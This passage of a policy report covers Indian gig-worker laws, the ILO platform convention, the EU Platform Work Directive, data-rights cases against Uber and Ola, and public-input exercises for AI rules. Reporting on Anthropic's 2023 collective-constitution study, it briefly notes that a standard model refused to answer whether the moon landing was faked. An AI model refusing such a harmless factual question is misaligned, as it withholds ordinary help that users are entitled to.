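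Anjali S. calls the levy "largely symbolic" because the porters' boards charge 30 to 40 per cent. The comparison fairly reflects what the fund can buy, but it exaggerates the difference in generosity. In Pune, most of the porters' levy is deferred pay, and a platform that suddenly owed 35 per cent would probably offer workers less for each job. A high levy is safest for workers who also negotiate their pay, so the lack of wage setting seems a more serious problem than the low levy.

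Anjali S. also points out that workers can have as many board seats as platforms and still know less, because the platforms hold the data. A merchant and a porter can both count sacks, but workers' representatives on the new boards may have to argue about a pay formula that only the platforms have seen.

The final criticism, that the laws neglect women workers and include nothing on sexual harassment, maternity or childcare, is only partly right. Karnataka counts maternity as part of social security, and Telangana plans to pay maternity benefits from its fund, but neither Act deals with harassment by customers.

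### What platforms and governments answer

Platforms say flexibility makes their work valuable. Urban Company, which sends beauticians and other workers to customers' homes, advertises women's freedom to work on their own terms. But Saranya said she had to be available in the evenings and for 13 hours every weekend, and had 15 minutes to reach each job the app automatically assigned her.

Maharashtra's porters kept their flexibility under boards that set binding rates, so even where platform workers do have flexibility, it isn't a good argument against a board that sets pay.

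The dispute over cost is mainly about whether platforms would have to pay twice. India's Code on Social Security, a national law passed in 2020, already provides for contributions from platforms. Swiggy, Zomato's parent company Eternal and other companies argue that Karnataka's law could make them contribute again, according to The News Minute's *Swiggy, Zepto, IAMAI move Karnataka HC against Gig Workers Act*. Karnataka's Act partly addresses this by counting its fee towards the national contribution and providing for any difference to be settled each year. But this only works if the central government accepts the arrangement, and so far it has sided with the companies.

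MediaNama notes that platforms usually rely on trade secrecy to resist disclosure. Their concern about publishing exact formulas is reasonable, since competitors could copy them and some workers could exploit them. But trade secrecy is a much less convincing reason not to tell a rider which factors affect her pay or why she lost her account. A platform can explain that refusing orders lowers a rider's priority without revealing the code or the precise weight of each refusal.

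State governments have mostly presented the laws as giving workers recognition and social protection. Telangana's labour minister, G. Vivek Venkataswamy, said the state wanted to give gig workers legal recognition and protect their dignity and livelihoods. This emphasis helps explain why benefits get more attention than pay, but not why Karnataka weakened its disclosure rule, since the stronger version would have cost the welfare fund nothing.

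### What has happened so far

Karnataka set up its board in January 2026. The board's chief executive then sent platforms notices telling them to form complaints committees, pay the fee and supply information. Further notices accused companies of not cooperating. On 27 June the companies and their association asked the Karnataka High Court to strike down the Act, the rules, the notices and the notification that created the board, according to Outlook Business' *Why India's Biggest Gig Platforms Have Taken Karnataka to Court*.

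On 3 July Justice M. Nagaprasanna refused to suspend the law but barred the state from taking coercive steps against the companies for the time being, on condition that they deposit the second-quarter fee with the court. The companies had offered a bank guarantee instead and said that a deposit would hurt their financial statements. The judge rejected both the offer and the objection and said the state was not asking for charity, Siddesh M S reported in *Gig Workers Act*. The court also called the fee "very meagre" compared with the platforms' own service charges. Uber brought a similar case later that month and got the same protection, according to The News Minute's *Uber moves Karnataka HC against Gig Workers Act, gets interim protection*.

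The judge also asked how the state would spend the money, mentioning earlier labour funds that governments had left unspent or misused. The state's lawyer promised that the state would not spend it until the court had decided the case. The court does not appear to have ruled on the law since, so the state cannot yet use the fees that companies have already deposited to pay anyone's hospital bills.

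The main legal question is whether a state can run its own system alongside the national one. Karnataka says it can, citing similar laws in Rajasthan, Bihar and Telangana. The central government told the court that Karnataka's Act was "parallel legislation" in an area the national Code already covers. If the court agrees, the other states' laws could be vulnerable too.

That would leave workers with much less. Sangeetha G (2026) reported in *Constitution of National Social Security Board for Gig Workers Notified* that the central government notified a National Social Security Board for gig, platform and other unorganised workers in October 2026. The board can design, recommend and monitor welfare schemes, but it has no say over pay, suspensions or algorithms. Gig workers also remain outside the other three national labour codes, which cover wages, industrial relations and working conditions.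 The new board may still help the platforms in court by making it easier to argue that a national system exists in practice. As recently as June, Gupta described the Code as largely unimplemented.

Telangana issued its order on the Act's commencement on 1 June 2026. In November there were still only projections of what the state's levy would raise. *Telangana Gig Workers Welfare Fund May Mobilise up to Rs 206 Cr* (Reddy, 2026) reports that a 2 per cent charge could raise up to 2.06 billion rupees a year. There seem to be no reliable public figures for how many workers either state has registered under its Act or how much each has collected. There is even less evidence on Rajasthan and Bihar.

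There is also no public evidence that any platform has explained its pay formula, changed an algorithm or restored an account because of these laws. Workers have got accounts back by other means. In 2021, four years before Karnataka had an Act, Zomato deactivated 51 delivery workers in Bengaluru, the state capital, after they organised a one-day strike against the move from fixed salaries to pay per delivery. A local union arranged a meeting with the company at the state labour department, and Zomato agreed to reactivate the accounts.

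## International and European rights over automated management

Karnataka's Act requires platforms to explain how workers can ask about the platforms' software, but doesn't specify what the answer must contain. Two texts from outside India are more specific. The ILO adopted its first treaty on platform work in June 2026, and the European Union passed a directive in 2024 that member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. Both give workers some control over automated management through four rights that people often treat as one.

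### Four different rights

Suppose a delivery app locks out a rider because she cancelled too many orders. A right to be informed means the platform has to tell her beforehand that software counts her cancellations. A right to an explanation means it has to tell her why it locked her out. A right to human review lets her ask a person to look at her case, and that person may see that the restaurants were closed and restore her account. If riders can negotiate over the system's design, they can ask the platform to stop counting cancellations at closed restaurants.

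Review matters a great deal to the person who gets it. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). But even after a review corrects one decision, the software can repeat the mistake with other riders. Only negotiation addresses the rule itself, and riders can hardly negotiate over a rule they don't know about.

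| Right | ILO convention | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Before work starts: that a system is in use and how far it affects the work | By the first working day and before changes: also the main factors and their relative importance |
| Explanation | On request, for significant decisions that harm the worker | For any decision that software takes or supports |
| Human review | "As appropriate", for unpaid money, suspension or dismissal | On request, with a written answer within two weeks |
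| Negotiation over design | Only through the general right to bargain collectively | Consultation with employees' representatives |

### The ILO convention

Delegates adopted the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) on 12 June by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to *ILO Adopts First Binding Global Standards for Gig Workers* (Particle.news, 2026). It passed much more easily than the home-based workers' convention did in 1996, when employers boycotted the committee. But the new convention takes effect only a year after a second country ratifies it. There was no public sign of any ratification by early December 2026, and if there has been none, it cannot take effect before December 2027.

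The convention covers all platform workers, including those who are self-employed or work informally. Governments may exclude "limited categories" after consulting both sides, but must give the ILO their reasons.

Under Article 13, platforms must tell workers and their organisations that software monitors them or makes decisions about their work. The article doesn't mention the factors the software uses, so a platform could probably comply with a few general sentences. Article 14 calls for "responsible use" of automated systems, in line with fundamental rights at work. This could help workers whom software penalises for striking. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

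Article 15 sets out the rights to an explanation and a review in loose terms. Platforms must review a suspension "as appropriate" and with "appropriate human involvement", but it is unclear from the text whether the reviewer must be able to overturn the decision. Governments can also take employment status into account, which might leave a self-employed rider with less protection than an employee.

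Workers can ask to see, correct or delete their personal data under Article 16. Article 17 bans suspensions on discriminatory "or otherwise unlawful grounds". The unlawful-grounds clause adds little, since a platform may still suspend a rider for refusing orders wherever national law allows it. Article 24 requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and platforms will presumably cite it whenever a worker asks about the pay formula.

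Article 3 commits governments to freedom of association and "effective recognition" of the right to bargain collectively. ILO members already had this general duty, but stating it for platform work is still useful, because competition law can obstruct bargaining there. No article requires a platform to negotiate over its software. Governments must consult the "most representative" workers' organisations when they put the convention into law. These will usually be the established union federations, which were slow to accept informal workers.

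The loose wording may be one reason so few delegates voted against the convention. That wording leaves most decisions to national parliaments, where platforms can lobby again.

### The EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, is much more exact. A platform must disclose the main factors its software uses, their relative importance and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment. Karnataka dropped similar provisions from its draft. A human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker, and the staff who oversee the software must have authority to override it.

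If a decision infringes a worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or stopping its use. In principle, one rider's complaint could therefore change the rule for everyone, which a ruling by Karnataka's board cannot do. However, this applies only when the platform has broken the law, and a pay formula can produce low pay without infringing anyone's rights.

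Some of the bans in Article 7 protect organising. Platforms may not process data about workers' private conversations, including those with their representatives, or use personal data to predict who will join a union or strike. They also may not process data on workers' emotional state or collect data while workers are off duty. These bans cover self-employed workers too.

Article 20 could help scattered riders find one another. Platforms must give workers a way to contact one another and their representatives privately, and may not monitor those conversations. This could greatly help a new union, because often only the platform knows who all the workers are. Riders may understandably distrust a channel that runs on the company's app, especially if managers have infiltrated their group chats before, as happened in India.

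The directive comes closest to negotiation in Article 13. A platform must inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce automated systems or substantially change how it uses them. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. In the earlier example of the app that changed how it rounds distances, the platform would have to pay for the riders' statistician, which removes part of Olson's problem. But consultation in EU law means an exchange of views and a dialogue, so the platform can go ahead without agreement.

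The right to consultation is also limited to representatives of people who are, or should be, employees. Self-employed riders' representatives can get information and request reviews where national law recognises them, but Article 15 does not include the consultation right in Article 13 among the rights they can use. Where employees have no representatives, the platform only has to inform them in writing.

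So the right to be consulted depends on the best-known part of the directive, which presumes that people are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise. Simet and Bacciarelli cite European Commission estimates that 43 million people in the EU work through platforms and that one in five is wrongly classified as self-employed. On those figures, most platform workers would probably have no right to be consulted even if every government applied the presumption perfectly.

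Article 25 asks governments to encourage collective bargaining, including over automated management, but doesn't oblige platforms to take part. Penalties for breaking the rules on automated systems are heavier than in India. Fines for data protection violations can reach the EU privacy law maximum of 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

### National laws at the deadline

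Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline for putting the directive into law, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report based on the news site EUobserver. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status.

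On the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. France was drafting a law, but its labour minister had said it would be late. Stawiska reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026) that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labour law. The directive bars governments from using it to justify reducing protection.

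A rider in Berlin generally cannot rely on the directive against a private platform until Germany passes a law. The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. Such fines press governments to act but don't compensate the workers. The delay also harms misclassified workers with existing contracts, because the directive's presumption covers only the period from 2 December 2026.

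### The drivers' cases in Amsterdam

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, binds companies directly, and drivers have used it for years. It lets people ask for their personal data and for meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. It also restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, supported drivers in three cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Most of the drivers belonged to a British union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU).

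TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that four drivers asked why Uber had accused them of fraud and dismissed them. In the other cases, six Uber drivers and three Ola drivers had not received all the personal data they had requested. The drivers also wanted to know how the companies assigned rides, set fares and calculated a "fraud probability score".

The court of first instance rejected Ola's argument that the drivers had no interest of their own in the data because the requests served only the union. It held that using data access to strengthen collective bargaining was not an abuse of the right, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. The ruling was valuable to organisers because a union can ask its members to request their data and then combine it.

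On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal granted most of the requests but rejected one driver's. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch legal commentary, the court required the companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their respective weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. The companies could withhold some details as trade secrets, but refusing all information was neither necessary nor proportionate.

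Uber said that staff had reviewed the dismissals. Employees in Kraków had done this review without ever hearing the drivers' side, and the court found that it was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber replied that its review was meaningful and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers, whom it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

At least two drivers still didn't get their explanation. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had sent them more about the human review, which the appeal judges had already dismissed, and nothing useful about the software's part in the decision. The union ADCU reported the ruling in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The penalty, 146 days at €4,000 a day, was owed to the two drivers and would keep growing until Uber complied. The judge suggested that Uber might be withholding information to protect its business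 model. It is unclear whether Uber ever gave the two drivers a proper explanation, or how much it told the others.

### What the organisations added

A dismissed driver has a personal reason to request an explanation, but little chance of getting one on his own. He has to know what to ask for, recognise an evasive answer and pay for years of litigation in another country. Worker Info Exchange and the union could spread the work and expense across many drivers' cases and keep the data for later use.

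A Dutch foundation has since sued Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries, in a case described in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*. For the foundation, economists at the consultancy Oxera used data from access requests to estimate the effect of Uber's automated pay and ride allocation. Their preliminary report found that 48 per cent of the Dutch drivers in the data earned less per hour than before, losing €7,508 a year on average. In Britain, two-thirds lost an average of £5,337. No driver could have produced these figures from his own payslips, but they come from one side of the case, and drivers who request their data may not be typical.

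French drivers went to a regulator instead. The human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed complaints from 171 of them, which led the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Uber and fine it €824,990,000 in August 2026. The authority found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings and had not told them enough about the suspensions. Uber has appealed but has stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. If so, drivers who never complained also benefited, which is a bigger result than an explanation for one driver. But neither the complaints nor the court rulings gave drivers a say in how Uber sets their pay.

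### A benefit claimant

The convention and the directive cover platform workers, so they don't protect a welfare claimant whose payments stop after a model scores her as a fraud risk. In the EU she can use the GDPR, but the Amsterdam court held that its right to an explanation covers only decisions made entirely by software. A welfare agency could argue that the right doesn't apply because an official looked at her score before stopping the payments.

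She could reply that the official merely approved the score, as the Uber drivers argued about the staff in Kraków, but to show this she would need to know how the office works. Metikoš criticises the court's reading, because an algorithm can be decisive even when a person signs the decision, and prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which granted a request in 2020 although the decision had not been fully automated.

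EU law has since moved in her favour. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also contains a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, even when an official makes the final decision. These systems include those that authorities use to assess benefit claims.

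Still, none of these rights lets claimants negotiate the threshold at which the agency stops payments, and claimants have no private channel like the directive's through which to find one another.

### A data worker hired through a contractor

The directive applies only to work performed in the EU, so it doesn't protect someone who labels images in Nairobi. It covers online work within the EU. People hired through an intermediary must get the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly.

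The ILO convention could apply to the worker in Nairobi. Unlike the Indian state laws, it also covers online work, and Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026) lists data work among the kinds the convention addresses. For the worker to benefit, Kenya would have to ratify the convention and decide which duties fall on the platform and which on the contractor. The work must also go through a platform. The convention may not apply if a developer sends images to a contractor whose managers hand them out, but it might if the contractor's own software assigns the tasks.

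Even then, the developer would probably count as the customer who requested the work, and the convention gives customers no duties towards workers. The worker could ask the contractor why her tasks stopped and learn that her accuracy score was too low. But the developer may have set both the required accuracy and a price that left her only a few minutes for each image, and she would have no right to question either.

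German food delivery has a similar problem because platforms use subcontractors. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's state governments, has suggested requiring platforms to employ riders directly, and in *Employees without Employers* (2026), Bronowicka and Kocher support a ban on subcontracted labour. Direct employment would give riders an employer that also controls the software. Germany could impose such a rule on a company that delivers meals in Berlin, but Kenya would find it much harder to make an American developer employ people in Nairobi, because the developer could move the work to another country.

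## Asking a sample of the public: surveys, online deliberation and citizens' assemblies

European law lets some platform workers question the software that manages them, but it gives benefit claimants and people shown in fake images no part in writing the rules. Developers have tried to learn what the wider public thinks by asking a sample of people. Sampling can reach people without going through an employer, a union or a membership list. A survey company can find 1,000 people in a few days, and if it picks them well, their answers will be close to what the whole population would have said.

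This is *representation by sample*, in which the people chosen stand for everyone else because they resemble the wider population in age, income, region and so on. In a membership-based organisation such as the waste pickers' union in Pune, by contrast, members can remove their leaders after a bad deal. Nobody elects survey respondents, and nobody can remove them. Their role ends when they submit their answers, and nobody is responsible for objecting if the developer then ignores those answers.

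Samples have a big advantage over organisations because they avoid Olson's problem. A survey company usually pays people for their time, so it can reach those who would never join a union. A random draw also can't favour existing members' friends and relatives, as the porters' gangs in Maharashtra did.

### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, trained what they believed was the first language model to follow rules gathered from the public (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

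A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and geography. The company did not track race, so the researchers couldn't match for it. They excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter was practical, but an AI system can affect people who know nothing about it, including many benefit claimants and people shown in fake images.

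Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing rules. Participants had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted a statement as irrelevant if a change to the constitution could not achieve what it called for, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

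Polis grouped the participants by how they had voted and found two groups. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the other. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 85 per cent in the other would score about 0.77. With 99 and 60 per cent it would score only about 0.59, so a statement needed support from both groups to score highly. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at about 0.72.

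They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In this kind of training, a model uses the instructions to pick the better answer from each pair, and the developer trains the final model to prefer the answers picked. The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

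About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, clear answers and adapting to people with disabilities. It also mostly described good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's more often listed things to avoid. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

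The public constitution did not make the model less capable. The public model scored 72.3 per cent on a test of general knowledge and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 72.4 and 85.2 per cent for the other model. It also showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. This fits the content of its constitution, but the researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its rules. They also trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

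People who compared the models found them about equally helpful. Their ratings for harmlessness differed slightly, but the measure is called "harmlessness" in the paper's text and "harmfulness" in its table, so it is unclear which model did better. The public model's answers to political questions were slightly less like those of Americans of every political leaning than the other model's were. The researchers think this was because it more often refused to give opinions. The public had asked for an impartial model, which would not necessarily give the same answers as the public.

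### What Anthropic did with the public constitution

Anthropic kept its own constitution but borrowed from the public one. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had drawn on this research to add a principle on respect for disability rights.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its AI model, Claude. According to the political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a small internal team wrote it with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts. The tens of millions of people who use Claude had no comparable part in it, nor did people who are affected by Claude but don't use it.

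In a podcast interview the following month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that representative governments could have input into the constitution, but said he would not do this today "because the legislative process is so slow" (quoted in Lovely (2026), *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*). That may be a good reason not to wait for a parliament, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic did not repeat the 2023 exercise. Landemore points out that in 2025 the company used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week. Those interviews were about how people used AI and what they hoped for from it, and only users could take part.

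### OpenAI's ranking study

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States, judged examples of a model's behaviour. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because the best answer seemed to be a matter of opinion. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their ranking, without having read the Model Spec, OpenAI's specification. OpenAI then had one of its reasoning models rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time.

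The 80 per cent figure measures agreement between people's choices and one OpenAI model's interpretation of the Model Spec, itself an OpenAI document. It doesn't measure approval of the Model Spec, which people had not been shown. OpenAI admits that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

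OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and separately a reasoning model drafted amendments and tested whether they brought the Model Spec closer to the participants' rankings. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

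OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Some proposals only clarified wording where participants and the Model Spec already agreed, while others would have changed a principle. The proposals OpenAI did not adopt were mainly in two areas, apparently political content tailored to particular audiences and erotica for adults. It explained that participants had judged each answer in isolation, without considering the risk of mass political persuasion or the safety of children.

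Those are reasonable concerns. Someone who ranks four versions of a campaign message can't see what would happen if a million people asked for one. But OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, so they could not answer the concerns or say whether OpenAI had understood them. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec's order of priority, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all the others.

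OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample was small, that the choice of prompts shaped the answers, and that the study looked for shared preferences instead of exploring why people disagreed. It concedes that a heavily automated process may not seem legitimate. It published the data, so outsiders can check its conclusions. It called the study a first iteration, but it is unclear whether a later round has changed the Model Spec.

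### Surveys of hopes and fears

Anthropic (2026) published its largest survey of the general public, the first Anthropic Public Record, in June. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans for it in November and December 2025. Respondents chose from lists of 17 hopes for AI and 20 possible harms. Sixty-four per cent were worried about job losses, and 71 per cent thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI.

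Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, while 43 per cent trusted independent experts. If these answers are right, a company that consults the public and then decides for itself is making a decision most people don't trust it to make.

A survey this large can measure the views of small groups. If a group makes up 0.5 per cent of the population, a sample of 1,000 will contain about five of its members, too few to draw any conclusion. A sample of 52,000 will contain about 260, enough to estimate their views to within roughly six percentage points. Anthropic used its large sample to compare states and occupations, and found that educators were among those most worried about people becoming dependent on AI. It could do the same for benefit claimants, but would have to ask about rules that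 affect them. The published questions covered general hopes, fears and policies rather than particular rules in Claude's constitution.

The wording of questions also strongly affects survey results. Austin cites a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. In Anthropic's survey, only 27 per cent chose slowing AI development for safety as one of the three most important things to do. These results are compatible, because people can favour a pause and still care more about making companies legally liable. But a politician could use the first to show strong demand for a pause, and a company could use the second to show that most people have other priorities.

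The table compares the three exercises.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 American adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over |
| Who set the questions | Researchers, then participants too | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who was missing | People abroad or unfamiliar with generative AI | People who cannot read English | People abroad or offline |
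| Who decided | Researchers on the text, Anthropic on its use | OpenAI's internal reviewers | Nobody, as there was no proposal |
| Appeal for participants | None announced | None announced | None announced |

The 2023 exercise gave participants the most freedom, since they could write their own statements, but the subject was still how a chatbot should behave. Participants could therefore influence the specification but not a deployment decision. For example, a statement that Anthropic should not sell its model to welfare agencies would probably have been removed as irrelevant, because it could not be implemented through a constitution.

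Lovely makes a broader version of this complaint. He argues that companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist, and that the exercise is little more than "market research" because the companies alone decide what to do with the answers. He is right about who holds the power, but market research does change products when a company fears losing customers. It offers much less to a benefit claimant, because the company's customer is the welfare agency.

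### How a fair sample can outvote the people harmed

Suppose a developer asks a perfectly representative sample of 1,000 adults whether its model should help officials select benefit claimants with irregular incomes for fraud checks. Ten of the 1,000 are such claimants. The checks would save each of the other 990 people $2 a year in tax, but wrongly stopped payments would cost each claimant $300 a year on average. In total, the checks would save 990 people $1,980 a year and cost ten people $3,000.

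If 90 per cent of the 990 support the rule and all ten claimants object, it passes with 891 of 1,000 votes. A larger sample wouldn't help, because 100,000 people chosen in the same way would produce the same result. Lagerspetz raised this problem about letting a million unaffected people vote on something that affects a thousand.

The scoring method from the 2023 exercise would probably not protect the claimants either, although it was meant to stop a majority from overriding a minority. Suppose Polis sorts the sample into groups of 600 and 400, with all ten claimants in the smaller one. Agreement would be 90 per cent in the larger group and about 88 per cent in the smaller, so the rule would score 0.79, above the cut-off of 0.72. If the ten claimants formed a group of their own, the score would be zero and the rule would fail. But Polis probably wouldn't group them that way, because it uses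 people's votes on all the statements, and claimants may well agree with everyone else that an AI should be honest and polite.

Majorities sometimes support the interests of small groups. The 2023 sample supported a principle on disability, probably because most people sympathise with disabled people and the principle would hardly burden anyone else. Claimants suspected of fraud can expect less sympathy, especially from people who think they themselves are saving money.

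A developer could recruit extra claimants and report their answers separately. This would show if a popular rule had no support among the people it would hurt. But the developer would have to know in advance whom the rule might hurt, and could still adopt the rule anyway.

### From surveys to citizens' assemblies

A *citizens' assembly* is a body of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Unlike a survey, it gives people time to change their minds. In the example, members could question an official who runs the fraud checks and a claimant whose payments stopped by mistake. Some of the 891 supporters might then decide that $2 a year wasn't worth it.

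If the people most affected by an AI system make up 1 per cent of the population, a randomly selected assembly of 100 people has about a 37 per cent chance of including none of them. Organisers therefore have to reserve seats for them, or at least call them as witnesses.

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) called for this approach soon after ChatGPT appeared. Companies have tested parts of it. OpenAI paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI could have done. In 2022, Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries for online small-group discussions about harassment in virtual reality. It then ran two smaller forums on generative AI.

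In August 2026 Landemore proposed a much larger consultation in three stages. AI companies would first use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never be allowed to do, and produce a draft global constitution within months. People would then discuss the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies would meet, and a global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, could approve, amend or replace the draft. No court could enforce the result, but Landemore hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has.

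The plan starts with the companies because nobody else can reach so many people so quickly. Landemore recognises the risks, including that AI models could distort the views they summarise. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found some models more secular or individualist than any of the societies surveyed. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, since American women did not gain a nationwide right to vote until 131 years after their constitution took effect.

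### An assembly to set the pace

A month later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argued for an assembly independent of both AI laboratories and governments. On 12 September 2026 Amodei had called for slower progress at the frontier, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed within hours. But Landemore and Tang argue that the companies cannot simply agree to slow down, because each fears that the others will carry on.

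They compare this to a stag hunt, a game theory situation in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, but will take the hare if they doubt that the others will stay.

For example, suppose slowing down is worth 4 to a laboratory if all the others slow down too, and nothing if any of them doesn't, while racing is always worth 3. A laboratory should slow down only if it thinks the chance that all the others will do so is above 75 per cent. With five laboratories, each 90 per cent likely to slow down, the chance that the other four all do is about 66 per cent, so a laboratory would keep racing even if it would like everyone to slow down.

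On this view, the companies need assurance more than punishment. Landemore and Tang think this requires a way to verify what each company is doing, and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators hired by a company to judge it against limits it chose would not convince a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity.

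A general sample suits this question better than the question about fraud checks, because the pace of AI development affects nearly everyone. Providing the assurance would be harder, because members of an assembly cannot inspect a data centre themselves and would have to rely on the evaluators for facts. It is also unclear why the US or Chinese government would trust a body that neither controls, and organisers would probably need the Chinese government's permission to select people in China.

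One Project's *How to Make AI* goes further and proposes a Global AI Assembly as part of a plan to give the public real power over AI's rules, goals, profits and ownership. The plan addresses Lovely's complaint better than a purely advisory assembly would. But the companies and their governments would have to give up much more, so they would have more reason to refuse.

### The Citizens' Track

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make public deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. Its interim secretariat is Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) considered five models for public participation in AI governance. One was a global assembly with a core group chosen by lot, alongside assemblies that communities would organise themselves.

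The campaign has kept both elements. It published a white paper around the time of its events in Geneva in July 2026, and later that month sent recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. In September it planned workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India.

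Community assemblies could suit some dispersed groups better than a global assembly. Speakers of a small language could hold their own assembly to discuss what the model gets wrong in their language, without being outvoted by people who aren't interested. But somebody has to organise it and persuade people to come, so Olson's problem applies here too, and those who come may not be typical of the group. Benefit claimants and people shown in fake images would be harder to bring together, because they often don't know who the others are. So far, the campaign has been asking governments and the United Nations to listen, and it has no power to make a developer respond.

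### How often governments follow assemblies

The best-known figures on whether governments follow assemblies' recommendations are encouraging but incomplete. In 2020 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, collected nearly 300 examples of assemblies and similar bodies, but it knew what happened afterwards for only 55 of them. In about three quarters of those, the authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in about one in ten they carried out none. The true record is probably worse, because governments are more likely to publicise recommendations they have followed. Counting recommendations also gives a new bicycle lane the same weight as a new tax.

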